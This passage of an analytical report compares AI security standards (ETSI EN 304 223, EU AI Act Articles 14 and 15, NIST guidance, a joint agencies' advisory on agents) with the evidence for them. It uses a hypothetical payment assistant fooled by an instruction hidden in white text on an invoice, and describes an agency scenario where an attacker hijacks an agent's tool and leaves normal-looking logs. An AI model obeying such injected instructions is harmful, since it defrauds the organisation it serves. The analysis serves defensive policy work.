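When ETSI launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated and continuous assessment, it argued that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining (ETSI, 2026). More frequent assessment would catch some failures earlier, but it would not help against an attack that the tests cannot detect.

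### Permissions and human oversight

Organisations may give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and they must assess the risk of those permissions. This requirement probably has the strongest experimental support of the main provisions, mainly from the tests of information-flow control.

However, the firm's assistant needs to read strangers' mail, see the accounts and make payments. The firm could grant all three permissions, write a risk assessment and comply with the ETSI standard because, unlike Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", the standard has no rule about dangerous combinations of permissions.

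The provisions on human oversight have a similar loophole. Developers and operators are advised, but not required, to make oversight possible. If they rely on oversight to control a risk, they must "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" that reduce the risk through that oversight. An organisation can avoid this duty by not listing oversight among its controls.

The scope of "verify" is also unclear. The firm could check that an approval screen appears before every payment and that the "reject" button works. Or it could plant harmless fake requests and count how many the clerk rejects. Only the second check could reveal the kind of careless approval that Anthropic found among users of its programming agent. The first check would probably be enough to comply, because the provision refers to technical measures.

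Monitoring follows the same pattern. Operators have to log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended ("should"). The firm could therefore comply without anyone reading the logs, even if they held a complete record of a fraud.

### The AI Act

The AI Act's strictest security rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The firm's spam filter and payment assistant are probably not high-risk, but the assistant probably would be if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

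The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, part of the burden on firms comes from delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

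Providers of high-risk systems will still need a plan for monitoring those systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for this plan. That could leave some providers only three months to use the template.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). It treats accidents and attacks separately, a distinction that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also draws. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and "resilient" to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article links "robustness" with faults and "cybersecurity"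 with attacks, so adversarial examples come under cybersecurity.

The paragraphs that follow the duty to resist attackers limit it by requiring security measures to suit the circumstances and risks. Without that limit, no known defence could meet the duty. "Where appropriate", the measures must address poisoned data, poisoned ready-made components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate, but the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

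Systems that continue to learn after sale must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would apply to a hiring system that learned from its own past choices. It does not specifically cover an outsider feeding the system false reports, but the general duty to resist attackers covers that.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. Providers must also enable overseers, as far as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, monitor it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

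The track study of drivers who had been told about their car's limits suggests that awareness does little to counter that tendency. The duty is also hard to divide between organisations. The provider designs the approval screen, but the customer decides whether a clerk sees five requests a day or 500. If the clerk approves everything, the provider and the customer can each plausibly blame the other.

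### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which the EU has formally linked to a law, are meant to give the law's words, such as "appropriate", a technical meaning. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the rules the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation. Following the standard may still help a provider prepare for Article 15, but it probably does not give the provider the legal presumption.

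The standard refers readers to a separate ETSI guide, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate systems against its provisions. Early in 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* said that the guide was still in development and that the British government would soon update its voluntary code to match the standard.

### NIST's controls and profile

In the United States, NIST is adapting two of its general security documents to AI, one of which is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that select and adjust these controls for particular uses, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running one or more agents.

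The other is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to aim for. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies these outcomes to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Neither the overlays nor the profile was final at the end of 2025.

A required control can be specific enough for an auditor to check directly, for instance by looking at whether an AI assistant's account has permission to delete files. A required outcome lets the organisation choose its measures, so it suits more kinds of system but gives the auditor less to check. Neither kind of requirement sets a passing score for robustness.

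### Advice on agents from national cyber agencies

The most direct official advice about agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the six, announced the guidance on 30 April. The guidance identifies five groups of risks: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability (NSA, 2026).

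The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be simplified or abolished instead of automated. People should approve any high-impact action, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

One hypothetical scenario in the guidance closely resembles the firm's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account performed every action. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at every request and keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them.

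The guidance lists measures side by side even though the strength of the evidence for them varies widely. It recommends least privilege and isolation, but also prompt-injection filters and a clear order of priority among instructions. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published filters, while fixed limits on permissions have a much better record. The agencies warn that input checks only partly reduce the risk, but the guidance would give a firm with a small budget little help in deciding what to buy first.

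They also recommend graduated autonomy, which means giving an agent more freedom as the organisation gains experience with it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do.

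Knowing when to grant more freedom is difficult, however. The six agencies write that the limits of current evaluations make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". Suppose the firm lets its assistant pay known suppliers up to $500, then raises the limit to $5,000 after three months without a loss. If no fraudster tried anything during those months, the firm has learned that the assistant performs well but almost nothing about its robustness to attack. The higher limit might also attract the first serious attack. The firm could learn more by hiring somebody to attack the assistant before each increase.

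### Requirements compared with the evidence

The next table compares the main requirements with the experimental results. "Shall" and "should" refer to the ETSI standard.

| Risk | Requirement | Evidence that the measure works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Record its origin (shall), including address and time (should) | Hashes expose files that changed after listing; the value of records for tracing poison is unmeasured | Somebody has to suspect the poison first |
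| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Rerun evaluations (shall) | Scans caught many backdoors that researchers had planted | Tests without the trigger can miss it, and no scan works on every model |
| Adversarial examples | Design the system to withstand attacks (shall); AI Act Article 15 | Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to at least 71.1% | This covers only very small changes, and neither text sets a required level |
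| Poisoned feedback | Repeat data checks (shall) | Voting among models gives guarantees against a few changes; ordinary checks have little evidence | A gradual attack can pass every check |
| Harmful update | Retest after a major update (should) | Tests can reveal refusals lost through fine-tuning | Retesting is optional and "major" is undefined |
| Prompt injection | Limit permissions to what the function needs (shall) | Information-flow control stopped the attacks in benchmarks | The function may need a dangerous combination of permissions |
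| Careless approval | Verify measures for oversight (shall); AI Act Article 14 | Results are often poor, though making people decide first reduces reliance on wrong suggestions | Neither text sets a share of bad requests that people have to catch |
| Copying a model | Control access, for example with query limits (shall) | Limits slow down some attacks | An attacker can open many accounts |
| Unnoticed attack | Keep logs (shall) and analyse them (should) | Support comes mostly from engineering practice | Nobody has to read the logs |

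Requirements are not worded more strictly where the evidence is stronger. Retesting a model after fine-tuning is only a recommendation, although experiments clearly show that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety. Record-keeping has strict wording but almost no experimental support. Records are still useful because they cost little to keep and investigators cannot recreate them after an attack, but an organisation should not count them as protection against one.

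### What compliance would mean for the firm

Suppose the firm meets the ETSI standard's specific requirements for its assistant. It trains its staff, analyses threats, assesses its supplier, reruns the supplier's evaluations and limits the assistant to the three permissions it needs. It tests the assistant with a public list of prompt injections, warns the clerk about the risks that remain, keeps logs and checks that the approval screen works.

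Then the invoice with the hidden line in white type arrives. The line's wording is not on the public list. The assistant proposes the payment, the clerk approves it, and the firm loses the money despite meeting those requirements.

The firm may also have broken the more general requirement that developers and operators ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which this system did not. The firm could answer that the same standard accepts that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. The standard also lets operators choose controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk. An auditor could reasonably accept either argument.

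A few measures outside the firm's checklist would have made the fraud harder, such as a fixed rule for new bank accounts and a phone call to the supplier. The standard's general duties to manage risk could justify both, but neither appears in its provisions.

### What documents, tests and audits can prove

Documents can prove that somebody did the required work, which is useful to customers. The AI Standards Hub expects the standard to give buyers a common baseline for contracts and make it easier to assemble evidence for audits. But a provider can have all the required documents even if its system did badly in testing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, so a report of 0% robust accuracy would still get a "yes".

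Test results contain more information but depend heavily on the attacker. If one supplier reports that a fixed list of old attacks succeeded 0% of the time and another reports that a strong adaptive attack succeeded 20% of the time, a buyer who compares the two rates may well choose the worse product.

An agreed passing score would not solve this by itself. Suppose a regulator allows an attack success rate of at most 1%, and a tester makes 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, twice the limit, the system will still pass about 40% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it would pass only about 1% of the time. A larger test makes the measured rate more precise, but the result will still be misleading if the attacks are weak or out of date.

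If a fixed set of attacks decided whether a product could be sold, developers would also train on those attacks, and their products' scores would rise faster than their robustness. The regulator could keep the attacks secret and replace them often, but then results from different years would not be comparable.

Auditors can check whether the documents match practice, for example by comparing an inventory of permissions with what the assistant can actually do. Nobody has a reliable test for backdoors, so auditors cannot certify that a model has none. An audit covers only one version, which the supplier may replace the following week.

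Fixed rules in ordinary code are much easier to audit. If the firm claims that its payment program blocks payments to any account missing from the supplier's file, an auditor can read the rule and submit 50 payments to unlisted accounts. The program passes only if it blocks all 50, and the wording of a hostile email doesn't affect the result. The auditor still has to check who can edit the supplier's file.

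A test report on the model itself is more informative if it describes the attackers' effort than if it only records a pass. It could state what the attackers knew, whether they adapted their methods to the defence, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. A buyer can compare a result such as "two experts with full details made 3,000 attempts, and four succeeded" with a similar one from another supplier, although it does not prove that the system is safe.

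### Broad principles or specific tests

The main argument for broad principles is that they outlast particular attacks. The ETSI standard does not use the word "agent", yet its rule on permissions applies directly to the firm's assistant. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but its duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs clearly covers it. A standard written in 2018 around the best tests of the time would have covered small changes to images but not instructions hidden in emails. Standards are also slow to change. ETSI took about eight months to turn its April 2025 specification into a European standard with very similar content.

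Broad principles also suit organisations with different sizes and risks. A hospital and a small shop both need to limit what an assistant can do, but a single list of tests would probably be too weak for the hospital or too expensive for the shop.

Critics can reply that a duty is unenforceable if nobody can check whether it has been met. Words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "as resilient as possible" let a careful organisation and a careless one both claim to comply. The careful one then spends more but gets no certificate for it. The vagueness can also create false confidence. ETSI's announcement of the standard quoted the chair of its AI security committee as saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in systems that are secure by design, but the standard itself includes a warning that a higher level of risk will remain.

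A law can combine the two approaches by stating the duty and leaving the tests to a separate document, which experts could revise every year without changing the law. The EU has chosen roughly this arrangement, with the AI Act at the top, harmonised standards below it and benchmarks for measurement. The Act already contains the duties, but the standards are late and it leaves others to develop the benchmarks. Until both exist, a customer who wants a measurable level of protection has to write it into the contract. The customer could, for example, require the supplier to report the results of adaptive attacks after every update, and to keep the old version available until the customer has run its own tests.
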